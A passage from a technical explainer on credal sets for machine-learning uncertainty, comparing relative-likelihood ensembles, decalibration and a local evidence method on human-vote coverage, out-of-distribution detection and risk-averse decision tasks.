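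Singh and colleagues instead have the person who will use the forecast pay the forecaster a share of whatever the resulting decision earns. This decision-maker explains beforehand how the decision will treat disagreement within the set, for example by averaging. If the forecaster knows the exact method, honesty is still not strictly best, because a forecaster who expects averaging can earn just as much by reporting only the average. The decision-maker therefore announces only a range of possible weightings and draws one at random after the report.

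Suppose the forecaster's interval for the probability of rain is 0.5 to 0.7. The decision-maker will draw a point from the reported interval, with every position equally likely, and both will be penalized by that point's Brier score. Under this rule, the honest interval is the unique best report, because it ensures that the decision uses the point the forecaster would have chosen at the drawn position. Reporting only 0.6 misses that point by up to 0.1 and adds about 0.0033 to the average penalty. Exaggerating the interval to 0.4–0.8 adds the same amount.

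This works only if the forecaster agrees to judge its own uncertainty by the announced weightings, which replaces the undecided set with an average when payment is made. The decision must also change with every change in the probabilities, as the size of a stake can. If the only choices are to answer, list or abstain, many different sets lead to the same decision and the same payment.

The relative-likelihood construction is still valid, but the theorem limits how a designer can choose α. Tuning α to minimise Seidenfeld and colleagues' interval penalty would push it towards 0, where the intervals are widest, and no other single-number score makes the right set strictly best for every forecaster. On data with known label distributions, a designer can instead check directly whether each set contains the true distribution.

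## Experiments that compare the sets with human label distributions

Measuring coverage requires known label distributions, which most data sets lack. Researchers usually use items that many people have labelled instead, and treat the vote shares as the true distribution. If 70 of 100 people label a picture "cat" and the other 30 label it "dog", the assumed distribution is 70% cat and 30% dog.

### Votes as a stand-in for the truth

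Löhr and colleagues tested their 2025 ensemble method on three such collections. ChaosNLI contains the sentence pairs that 100 people each judged. CIFAR-10H adds 511,400 labels from 2,571 online workers to the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. QualityMRI contains magnetic resonance scans that several radiologists rated for image quality.

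| Data | Items | Labels per item | Classes | Average entropy of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 3 | 0.93 bits |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | about 51 | 10 | 0.22 bits |
| QualityMRI | 310 | several | 2 | 0.78 bits |

Entropy measures how evenly the votes split. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when two answers tie. An entropy of 0.22 bits corresponds to a 96–4 split between two classes, and 0.78 bits to a 77–23 split, so people rarely disagree about the CIFAR-10 photographs but often disagree about the scans and the sentences.

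Vote shares are estimates of how all possible labellers would vote. Suppose that half of them would call a photograph a cat, and a classifier reports the narrow and correct interval of 0.45 to 0.55. With 51 labellers, the observed share falls inside that interval only about 60% of the time, so the test would mark the classifier wrong on about 40% of such photographs. This noise affects narrower sets more.

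It is also unclear what the votes measure. If 40% of people label a blurry photograph of a dog "cat", their votes estimate the chance that another person would say "cat", which may be very different from the chance that the animal is a cat. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues accept this by treating the labelling process as part of what generates the data, and they set aside any doubts the labellers have.

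That position makes sense if the training labels come from the same labellers as the votes. They do for ChaosNLI and QualityMRI, where the training labels are drawn at random from the vote shares. But for CIFAR-10, the votes exist only for the 10,000 test photographs, so the networks learn from the ordinary labels of the other 50,000. More ordinary labels would not necessarily teach a network how often online workers mistake a deer for a horse. A credal set could therefore contain the true distribution of the ordinary labels and still fail the test.

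### Starting networks in the corners

All possible distributions over three classes form a triangle. Each corner gives one class a probability of 1, and the centre gives every class the same probability. The equivalent shape for any number of classes is called the probability simplex.

Löhr and colleagues start every network in their ensemble except the best fit in a corner. With 20 networks and α = 0.8, each of the other 19 trains until it reaches its own target relative likelihood, and the targets are evenly spaced from 0.8 to about 0.99. A network computes a raw score (a logit) for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, so adding 100 to one class's score in the last layer makes an untrained network practically certain of that class for every photograph. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the first of the 19 starts out certain of "airplane", the second of "automobile", and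 so on until the eleventh, which starts with "airplane" again.

An ordinary ensemble uses neither the targets nor the corners. Its networks cluster near the best fit because each trains until it fits as well as it can, and nothing encourages them to differ. On CIFAR-10, the 20 networks of an ordinary ensemble had accuracies between 94.1% and 94.5%. In the relative-likelihood ensemble with α = 0.8, the best-fitting network reached 93.5% and the others ranged from 86% to 91%. If α = 0.8 defines the plausible set, an ordinary ensemble will hardly ever include the set's worst-fitting models.

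Stopping early produces networks with lower likelihoods, but these may not include the plausible model that gives the lowest probability at a new input, which is the model that should set the lower bound there. Ideally, that model would fit the training data very well and differ from the best-fitting model only at the new input. A half-trained network is instead somewhat less accurate nearly everywhere. The ensemble could therefore give intervals that are too wide for familiar inputs and too narrow for unfamiliar ones.

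On ChaosNLI, Löhr and colleagues varied the number of networks from 1 to 50 and found that the trade-off between coverage and efficiency stopped changing at around 20. A 30th network trained in the same way therefore adds little, but the 20 could still miss much of the full set. The paper doesn't test for this, but one could apply the same method to a model small enough for exact calculation, such as the naive Bayes classifiers in the previous section, and compare the resulting intervals with the exact ones.

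Twenty networks also cover three classes better than they would cover a thousand. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used ten networks for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so at least 990 classes had no network that started in their corner.

The size of the starting push also affects coverage. Löhr and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 on ChaosNLI. Small values gave low coverage. At 500, ensembles with a high α had higher coverage than those with a low α, the reverse of what the theory predicts, probably because some networks never reached their targets.

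### Results against four rival methods

The 2025 paper compares the ensemble with four other ways of producing credal sets:

- The credal wrapper trains an ordinary ensemble and draws a box around its predictions.
- Credal ensembling also trains an ordinary ensemble, but it can discard the predictions furthest from the average, and it takes the convex hull of the rest.
- The credal interval network has two outputs for each class, a lower and an upper probability. Its training applies the loss for the lower probabilities only to the half of the examples with the highest losses.
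- The credal Bayesian network trains several Bayesian networks with different priors, draws one prediction from each, and takes the convex hull.

The comparison leaves out conformalized credal sets because they need vote shares for calibration, which the other methods don't need. Löhr and colleagues implemented all the rival methods themselves, and had only the original paper's general description to work from for the Bayesian one.

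Each cell shows coverage, then efficiency, averaged over three runs. The credal ensembling results are for the version that discards nothing, which had the best coverage of the method's versions.

| Method | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 85%, 0.31 | 75%, 0.77 | 80%, 0.26 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.4 | 71%, 0.36 | 68%, 0.82 | 75%, 0.29 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 56%, 0.49 | 63%, 0.86 | 68%, 0.36 |
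| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 41%, 0.63 | 58%, 0.89 | 61%, 0.42 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 25%, 0.76 | 50%, 0.95 | 50%, 0.53 |
| Credal wrapper | 45%, 0.61 | 45%, 0.96 | 36%, 0.61 |
| Credal ensembling | 30%, 0.61 | 0%, 0.96 | 33%, 0.61 |
| Credal interval network | 0.1%, 0.98 | 9%, 1.00 | 19%, 0.79 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 20%, 0.65 | 33%, 0.87 | 78%, 0.18 |

The main advantage of the relative-likelihood ensemble is its range of coverage. Lowering α gives it high coverage, which none of the other methods compared reaches on ChaosNLI or CIFAR-10. Where the two can be compared directly, the ensemble is not clearly better than the credal wrapper. On ChaosNLI, the wrapper's result lies almost exactly on the curve that the ensemble traces as α changes.

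The value of α is a poor guide to coverage. At α = 0.8, the sets contain the human distribution for 41% of the sentence pairs and 61% of the scans. At α = 1, only the best-fitting model should remain, so the set should be a single point. In practice, the predictions of the networks that reach this target still differ enough for the sets to contain the human distribution for between a quarter and a half of the items, which is the underspecification described earlier.

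These figures can be compared with a random baseline that ignores its input. The baseline reports the full range from 0 to 1 for 41% of items, chosen at random, and a single arbitrary distribution for the rest. Its coverage is about 41% and its efficiency is 0.59. The relative-likelihood ensemble has the same coverage on ChaosNLI and an efficiency of 0.63, which is barely better. The same comparison on QualityMRI at α = 0.8 gives 0.42 for the ensemble and 0.39 for the baseline. The gap is large only on CIFAR-10, at 0.89 against 0.42, and there the votes are so close to unanimous that a confident network with narrow intervals near 0 and 1 will often be right.

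The ensemble's intervals might still be more useful than the lottery's if they are wider where the network is more likely to be wrong. Average coverage and average efficiency cannot show whether they are, because neither measures which items get the wide intervals.

Another reason QualityMRI is a weak test is that the networks learned next to nothing from so few scans. The best-fitting network classified 60% of the scans correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62%. A wide set was therefore the right response. The Bayesian method's average coverage there also comes from very unstable results, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over the three runs. Two runs that returned nearly the full range and a third that covered about a third of the scans would produce that spread.

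### Boxes and hulls

The credal wrapper and this version of credal ensembling train the same kind of networks and differ only in the shape they put around the predictions, which is a box for the wrapper and a hull for credal ensembling. On ChaosNLI both have an efficiency of 0.61, but the box covers 45% of the sentence pairs and the hull covers 30%. On QualityMRI, which has two classes, the shapes are identical and the two methods score almost the same. The wrapper's higher coverage on ChaosNLI therefore comes largely from the box.

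On CIFAR-10, the hull covers none of the human label distributions. Löhr and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the sets, but zeros in the human distributions may also contribute. Nearly every photograph has some class that received no votes, while a network normally gives every class a probability above zero. A weighted average of positive numbers is never zero, so a strict coverage check would fail almost every time. The zeros can't be the full explanation, since the Bayesian method also uses a hull and covers 33%.

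In the November 2026 *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues scored the same ensembles with both a hull and a box, allowing a margin of error of 0.005. On MiceBone, a collection of microscope images of mouse bone, credal ensembling covered 3.1% of the images with the hull and 3.6% with the box. On artificial images of coloured circles and ellipses, it covered 23% with the hull and 31% with the box.

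### A second round of tests

That benchmark also has less favourable results for the relative-likelihood ensemble. Hofman and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the 2025 team, trained ten networks per method, starting from a larger pretrained network. Their general setting for the relative-likelihood method is α = 1. The table gives coverage with boxes for all three methods, followed by efficiency.

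| Method | MiceBone | QualityMRI | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood | 4.5%, 0.84 | 83%, 0.33 | 8.4%, 0.91 |
| Credal ensembling | 3.6%, 0.88 | 27%, 0.87 | 31%, 0.88 |
| Credal wrapper | 2.9%, 0.86 | 23%, 0.87 | 30%, 0.88 |

On MiceBone, all three methods do worse than the lottery. The sets miss the human distribution mainly because the predictions at their centres are wrong. On average, about 22% of the probability in the ensemble's mean prediction would have to move to another class to match the votes, but the intervals are only 0.12 to 0.16 wide. The networks make similar errors, so their predictions differ too little for the sets to include the human distribution.

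The same explanation fits the artificial images, where the mean prediction of the relative-likelihood ensemble was off by 30%, compared with 20% for the other two methods, and its intervals were slightly narrower. Its high coverage on QualityMRI comes with very wide intervals and was measured on about 60 test scans.

### Total or average likelihood

Taken literally, the threshold is very strict for a large training set. At α = 0.8, a model's total log-likelihood over the training set may be at most log(1/0.8) = 0.22 below the maximum. A network that misclassifies a photograph gives the right label a probability of at most 0.5, so its log-likelihood for that photograph is at least 0.69 lower than that of a network nearly certain of the right label. A single extra mistake among 50,000 training photographs would thus lower the total by at least three times the permitted amount, unless the network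 did better on other photographs.

The networks that passed at α = 0.8 nevertheless had test accuracies as low as 86%, against 93.5% for the best fit. Networks that agree on the training photographs can differ on the test photographs, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a total allowance of 0.22, especially in networks that stopped training early. The results are much easier to explain if the experiments averaged the log-likelihood over the photographs, which would make 0.22 the allowance per photograph. This is an inference, because Löhr and colleagues define the likelihood as a product and don't mention averaging.

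If the inference is right, the thresholds were far looser than they look. A network whose log-likelihood is 0.22 lower per photograph has a true relative likelihood of 0.8 to the power 50,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁸⁴⁶. Such loose thresholds would also explain how a network with a test accuracy of 49% could count as plausible at α = 0.2.

Averaging would also keep the sets from narrowing as data accumulate, as in the coin example when the threshold is on the average loss per toss. Such a set still contains the predictions that fit about as well as the best one, but it no longer measures uncertainty that more data would reduce.

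### Decalibration

The decalibration method of Hofman and colleagues needs only one trained network, whose raw scores it shifts. Adding a number t to the score of one class changes that class's probability from p to

p(t) = p × eᵗ / (p × eᵗ + 1 − p)

In other words, the odds of the class are multiplied by eᵗ, and the other classes share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. A shift counts as plausible if it keeps the training likelihood high enough:

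sum over training examples of [log p(label, after shift) − log p(label, before shift)] ≥ log α

The lowest and highest shifts that satisfy this condition give the two ends of the interval at every input.

These limits are easy to find. Raising the score of "cat" increases the probability of the right label for photographs of cats and decreases it for all others. Hofman and colleagues prove that the sum of these effects is a concave function of t, so it has a single peak and falls on both sides. It therefore crosses log α at most once on each side, and a computer can locate each crossing by repeatedly halving a range. The probability of "cat" always rises with t, so no shift between the limits gives a more extreme value. Ten classes need 20 searches in total, however many new photographs there are.

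The coin is the best case for decalibration because its model has only one probability, and shifting the model's score can produce any chance of heads between 0 and 1. After six heads in ten tosses, with α = 0.147, decalibration returns exactly the interval found earlier, 0.30 to 0.85. For a neural network, the shifts produce only a small part of the set of plausible models.

The experiments shift one class at a time because, if several were shifted together, the search for a class's lowest probability could get stuck in one of many local solutions. The highest probability would still be easy to compute, and shifting several classes would explore more of the plausible models.

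Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison with human votes. On CIFAR-10, decalibration beat the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and about matched it at medium coverage. It also beat the credal wrapper, the interval network and the Bayesian method. On ChaosNLI, it could reach both high and low coverage, with results similar to the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and to credal ensembling at low coverage. On QualityMRI, it again beat the relative-likelihood ensemble.

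Training was also much faster, taking 36 minutes for the one network, three and a half hours for a relative-likelihood ensemble of ten, and about six hours for an ordinary ensemble of ten.

The formula for decalibration adds up the log-likelihoods, but the results again suggest that they were averaged. On ChaosNLI, Hofman and colleagues report that decalibration with α = 0.95 beat the Bayesian method, which had covered 20% of the sentence pairs in the 2025 tests. If the log-likelihoods were summed over the roughly 2,500 training pairs, the allowance of log(1/0.95) = 0.05 would permit a shift of only about 0.015 for a network as unsure as theirs. That would change no probability by more than half a percentage point, and intervals that narrow would be unlikely to contain the votes for a fifth of the pairs.

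### Large pretrained models

Decalibration needs only a model's scores, so it also works for models that outsiders can't retrain, such as TabPFN. TabPFN is a network for tabular data, and its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial data sets. It takes a new table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of other rows without changing its weights.

Ordinary tables have no vote shares, so Hofman and colleagues fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to each table and treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones. They then drew new labels from those probabilities and gave the relabelled table to TabPFN. The resulting credal sets were small and often contained the forest's distribution.

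This design avoids the noise in human votes because a model produced the true distribution, so it is known exactly. But that model is fairly simple. Hofman and colleagues limited the depth of the trees to keep the probabilities from being too extreme, which makes the problem easier than many real tables would.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, scores how well a caption fits an image. It classifies a photograph by comparing the scores of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Its training data are not public, so Hofman and colleagues measured likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training photographs instead. With CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and SigLIP-2, the sets had both high coverage and high efficiency.

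CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship in a dock, out of the water, but the intervals were wide for every class, and those for ship, truck and automobile reached the highest values. For another picture, which people were split between labeling as a cat and a dog, the credal set contained the human distribution even though CLIP's best guess was wrong.

CLIP classified 89% of the photographs correctly with English captions, 34% with Chinese ones and 9% with Swahili ones. For a picture of a bird, its prediction was confident with English captions, but it gave wide intervals for all ten classes with Chinese and Swahili ones. The Swahili word for "bird" also means "airplane", so a clearer caption might help to separate those two classes, but more photographs of birds would not.

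The theory applies less well to these models. Training a network on CIFAR-10 adjusts its scores to the ten classes, so a shift in either direction worsens its fit. CLIP did not have that training, so some shifts will improve its fit. The method then compares each shift with CLIP's original likelihood instead of the highest available one, so it accepts shifts that the definition of relative likelihood would exclude.

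### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Every input gets the same shift t, but the effect depends on the probability p. When t is small, p changes by about t × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero near 0 and 1.

| Original probability | After a shift of −0.2 | After a shift of +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.992 |

If the network gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, its lower probability is still 0.988. Under the cost rule from the previous section, the system would give that answer even if the penalty for a mistake were 80 times the reward for a right answer. Lowering the probability to 0.5 would take a shift of −4.6.

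Hofman and colleagues found a case of this in medicine. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, classifies pictures of skin conditions with 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for CLIP. But it misclassified a picture of a melanoma with high confidence and narrow intervals, while CLIP classified the same picture correctly and gave wider intervals.

The same problem arises with unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network has learned the right values for inputs A and B from the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.3, and happens to output 0.5 for C, which was not in its training data. At α = 0.147, using the total likelihood, the largest plausible shifts are about 0.16 in either direction.

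| Input | Decalibration | A free probability for each input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| B | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| C (never seen) | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0 to 1 |

The intervals at A and B are nearly right. The one at C is far too narrow, and training the network on more examples from A and B would narrow it further, although those examples contain no information about C.

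Decalibration matched or beat ensembles of 20 networks in the tests against human votes, even though its intervals cannot reflect how much data the network has seen near a given input. The test photographs, sentence pairs and scans all come from the same collections as the training data. On such items, a method can apparently score well by giving wide intervals to probabilities near 0.5 and narrow ones to probabilities near 0 or 1. Good results in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a set measures epistemic uncertainty. Decalibration falls behind the ensembles at recognising photographs from other collections.

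Coverage could be measured on unfamiliar inputs that still fit the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as photographs of cats and ships from a different camera, by having people vote on the labels. A photograph of a house number fits none of the classes, so there is no true distribution over them for a credal set to contain.

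## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs and on rejecting doubtful cases

If a credal set reflects what the training data leave undecided, it should at least be wider for a photograph of a house number than for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. A coverage test can't use the house number, so researchers instead mix familiar inputs with out-of-distribution ones, which come from a different source than the training data, and rank them all by an uncertainty score. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

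A second common test uses only familiar inputs. The classifier rejects the cases with the highest uncertainty, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 photographs right, and 16 of its 20 mistakes are among the 20 photographs it is most uncertain about. Rejecting those 20 photographs raises its accuracy to 76 out of 80, or 95%, while rejecting 20 at random would leave it at about 80%. The average accuracy over all rejection rates is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve.

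### Turning a set into a score

Both tests need a single number for each input. Löhr and colleagues used a score that Abellán, Klir and Moral proposed in 2006 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It takes the highest and the lowest entropy of any distribution in the credal set and subtracts:

score = maximum entropy − minimum entropy

The maximum represents total uncertainty, the minimum represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them represents epistemic uncertainty. This difference is 1 bit for the untested coin and 0 for the coin known to be fair. At α = 0.147, it is 0.40 bits after six heads in ten tosses and 0.04 bits after 600 heads in 1,000.

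Unfortunately, the score also depends on where the set lies. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.03, while an equally wide one from 0.8 to 1 scores 0.72, about 25 times as much, because entropy changes slowly near an even split and quickly near certainty.

This is a serious problem for decalibration, which shifts the scores of one trained network by the same amount for every input. The table shows a two-class network with shifts of 0.2 in each direction.

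| Original probability | Interval | Width | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.036 | 0.114 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 to 0.992 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

The input the network is least sure about has the widest interval but the lowest entropy score. If the network is confident about familiar photographs and unsure about strange ones, the entropy score can be lower for the strange ones.

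González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that the entropy difference has no clear meaning of its own because it is only the remainder of a subtraction. Their epistemic score is instead half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, where distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one into the other. With two classes, this is half the interval's width, so the intervals 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 1 both score 0.1. If two plausible models give cat, dog and fox probabilities of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), turning the first into the second would move 0.4 to dog, so the score is 0.2.

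The scores were tested by rejecting cases from 64 tabular data sets. On the 59 with at most ten classes, the average area under the curve was 86.8 with the distance score and 79.5 with the entropy difference. The distance score was also much faster to compute, taking 0.004 seconds per data set instead of about nine. But scores for aleatoric uncertainty did better than either, at 89.2. For familiar inputs, mistakes seem to be likely mainly when the case is a close call, which has little to do with disagreement between models.

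González-García and colleagues acknowledge that one badly trained network can distort the distance score, because the score depends on the two most extreme members of the ensemble. This matters for a relative-likelihood ensemble, which includes poorly fitting networks on purpose.

Using a score that ignores the location of the intervals can make detection of unfamiliar inputs better or worse, depending on the method. In their October 2026 paper, Löhr and colleagues repeated their tests using the average width of the intervals in place of the entropy difference. Decalibration improved on all six unfamiliar collections, for example from 0.911 to 0.942 on house numbers. The credal wrapper, which draws a box around the predictions of an ordinary ensemble, got slightly worse on all six, so the entropy difference's dependence on location can evidently help detection even though it is a defect in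 a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### The conflict over α

For the 2025 test, Löhr and colleagues trained relative-likelihood ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10. They mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with 10,000 images from each of five other collections in turn. The table shows AUROC for three of those collections, next to the coverage of the human votes on CIFAR-10.

| α | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
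|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 0.906 | 0.884 | 0.936 |
| 0.6 | 63% | 0.862 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| 0.4 | 68% | 0.739 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.676 |

Lowering α raises coverage but makes detection of unfamiliar inputs much worse. At α = 0.2, an image of a house number scores higher than a CIFAR-10 photograph only 58% of the time.

The sets for familiar photographs have to be wide to contain the human votes, but narrow to make house numbers stand out. Lowering α adds networks that stopped earlier in training, and their predictions differ on familiar photographs as well as strange ones. The sets for strange inputs are already wide and have less room to grow, because with ten classes the score can't exceed 3.3 bits. The gap between the scores of familiar and strange inputs therefore shrinks. If α were low enough, every set would contain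 all possible distributions, every input would get the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

No value of α in the table gives both high coverage and good detection, because the ensemble's extra members are half-trained networks rather than networks that fit the data well and differ only where there are no data. The definition of the set does allow both. In the earlier example, input A was positive 450 times in 500 and input C never appeared. If the model class gives each input its own probability, then even at α = 0.01 the interval at A runs only from 0.85 to 0.94, while the interval at C runs from 0 to 1, so a low α would give both high coverage and good detection.

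### Why α = 1 gives a set at all

At α = 1, the set is a single point only if no models tie for the best fit. In the example with A and C, models do tie, because the probability at C doesn't affect the fit. The interval at A therefore has no width while the one at C still runs from 0 to 1, which separates the two inputs about as well as any detector of unfamiliar inputs could.

Large networks come close to this situation. At α = 1, all the targets in the training procedure equal 1, so each network trains until its likelihood roughly matches that of the reference network, which is only an estimate of the best fit. The networks reach that likelihood with different weights. They mostly agree on photographs like those in the training set and disagree more on others.

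An ensemble trained this way is nearly an ordinary ensemble, except that each network starts with a large bias towards one class. Its results are also nearly the same as those of the credal wrapper, which scored 0.957 on house numbers, 0.916 on CIFAR-100 and 0.952 on clothing. The good detection at α = 1 is therefore evidence for ensembles, but it provides little evidence about the likelihood threshold.

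Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. At α = 0.95, the 2025 ensemble had an AUROC of 0.917 on house numbers, but the same method at the same α had 0.969 when Löhr and colleagues ran it with ten networks in 2026. That gap is larger than the gaps between most of the competing methods. The 2026 paper also describes 0.95 as the setting that detected unfamiliar inputs best in 2025, but α = 1 did better on all five collections that year.

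### Counting evidence near each input

The October 2026 method gives up on finding plausible networks. It asks which distributions are plausible at one particular input, given the labels of similar training examples. It needs one trained network and works as follows:

1. Pass the new input and the training examples through the network and record the numbers in its second-to-last layer, called features. On CIFAR-10, each photograph becomes a list of 512 numbers.
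2. Give each of the 200 nearest training examples a weight between 0 and 1, which falls with the distance d between its features and those of the new input: w = exp(−d² / 2σ²).
3. Add up the weights for each class. The total over all classes is the evidence e, and each class's share of it is the estimated probability p̂.
4. Keep every distribution p for which KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

The last step uses the coin formula from the first section, with the amount of evidence in place of the number of tosses. Suppose cats make up 90% of the evidence near a photograph, and α is 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments.

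| Evidence e | Largest allowed mismatch | Interval for cat |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0017 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 0.002 to 1 |

Evidence falls quickly with distance. The method sets σ to 0.55 times the typical distance between a training example and its nearest neighbour. An example at that distance gets a weight of 0.19, and one twice as far away gets 0.0013. Two hundred neighbours can therefore supply evidence of about 38 at the typical distance, but only 0.27 at twice that distance.

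The evidence has to fall this quickly because α = 0.95 is strict. If all the nearby examples are cats, the lower probability of cat is α raised to the power 1/e, where e is the evidence. With evidence of 0.3, less than a third of one training example, that is still 0.84. The coin had the same problem after a single toss. The interval becomes wide only when the evidence is close to zero, so the method relies on unfamiliar inputs being far from everything in the training set.

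The local method may avoid the early-stopped ensemble's trade-off between coverage and detection. Löhr and colleagues report that its sets for CIFAR-10 photographs had high coverage of the human votes and good efficiency as α varied. But they did not repeat the detection tests at other values of α, so the trade-off could still appear.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

In one set of experiments, Löhr and colleagues damaged familiar images, for instance by adding noise or blur, at five levels of severity. They used 11 kinds of damage on microscope pictures of blood cells (BloodMNIST) and 15 on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy fell as the damage got worse. On the blood cells, the local method's credal sets grew much more than those of the other credal methods, which grew only slightly. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but weaker. This is a fairer test than most, because a damaged picture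 of a blood cell still has a correct label, and the falling accuracy confirms that greater uncertainty was justified.

They also tested detection of unfamiliar collections, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the blood cells. Both the relative-likelihood ensemble and decalibration used α = 0.95.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Local method | Relative-likelihood ensemble | Credal wrapper | Decalibration |
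|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | scenes (Places365) | 0.941 | 0.917 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| Blood cells | tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.906 | 0.573 | 0.773 | 0.730 |
| Blood cells | skin (DermaMNIST) | 0.962 | 0.288 | 0.637 | 0.698 |
| Blood cells | breast scans (BreastMNIST) | 0.983 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.095 |

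On CIFAR-10, the local method's lead is small but consistent. On the medical images, the other methods often do worse than guessing. The relative-likelihood ensemble gave a breast scan a higher score than a blood cell only 4% of the time. Its networks presumably agreed on the same wrong class for the scans, which would make its credal sets very narrow.

An AUROC of 0.04 is as informative as one of 0.96 if the user knows to reverse the score. But the user cannot know when to do that, because the same kind of ensemble ranked house numbers correctly and breast scans in reverse, and nothing in its output distinguishes the two cases.

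The local method's success depends on its features, which a network learned for telling the training classes apart. The paper lists sensitivity to the quality of these features as a limitation that needs more study. The method also rescales the features as strongly as it can while keeping predictions on the training data accurate. This is sensible, but tuning on familiar data can't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will land far from the training data.

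### A risk-averse decision rule

The same paper pairs these sets with a rule for users who care most about the worst outcomes. These users' measure is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share τ of cases (the worst tenth when τ = 0.1).

Minimising this measure changes the best forecast even when the true distribution is known. Suppose an outcome has an 80% chance, and the penalty for a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If only the part of a penalty above 0.5 counts, the best forecast is about 61%, not 80%. This is the lowest forecast for which the likely outcome's penalty doesn't exceed 0.5. It therefore leaves as much probability as possible for the unlikely outcome, which reduces the penalty if that outcome happens.

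With a credal set the true distribution is unknown, so the rule guards against the worst member. It chooses the forecast p that minimises

the largest value, over all q in Q(x), of the expected value under q of max(loss − v, 0)

where v is the loss above which an outcome starts to matter. This is Γ-maximin applied only to the large losses. The method picks v using separate data, by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest tail loss.

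In the driving task, a simulated car crosses a grid to a goal. The short route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The car gets 40 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step and 8 for a crash, so the short route earns 20.4 points on average and the detour earns 14. The car plans from records that contain 1,000 crossings of every ordinary cell but only a few of each hazard cell.

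Löhr and colleagues compared three planners:

- A planner that trusts the observed crash rates and maximises the average reward took the short route in most runs and crashed in 27% of drives.
- A planner that trusts the same rates but minimises the tail risk also drove into the hazards while the records were few. If no crash is on record, its estimated risk is zero and there is no tail to avoid.
- The planner with credal sets and the risk-averse rule never crashed, however many or few observations it had.

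The third planner's caution comes from the upper probability. With α = 0.15 and no recorded crash, the highest plausible chance of a crash in a cell is 0.85 after one crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. When there are enough records to make the danger plain, the tail measure alone rules out the short route. Caution loses about six points per drive on average, which a user who doesn't mind crashes would rather keep.

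A cautious planner also needs good data on the safe detour. Even after a thousand crossings of a cell without a crash, a crash rate of 0.0019 per crossing is still plausible, which gives a 4.6% chance of a crash over the 25 cells before the goal. With far fewer records of the ordinary cells, the planner could not treat any route as safe.

The results were more mixed in a simulated hospital, where a program had to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a penalty of 20, and the training data had only about six examples of an unusual form of sepsis. Compared with an ordinary network, the local sets with the risk-averse rule cut the average penalty in the worst tenth of cases from 10.2 to 6.7, but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. The credal wrapper with the same rule also reduced the worst penalties, but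 by admitting nearly everyone. With 30 examples instead of six, the wrapper did slightly better than the local method on the worst tenth, averaging 6.36 against 6.49.

The method's weakest point is its reliance on learned features, which neither of these two simulations tests. The car computes its sets from plain counts, as in the coin example, and the hospital program measures similarity on the patients' recorded data. A test on tissue slides does use learned features. In that test, the local sets with the rule matched or beat the alternatives on the worst losses at every level of image damage, though their average loss was a little higher when the damage was slight.

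### The *probly* benchmark

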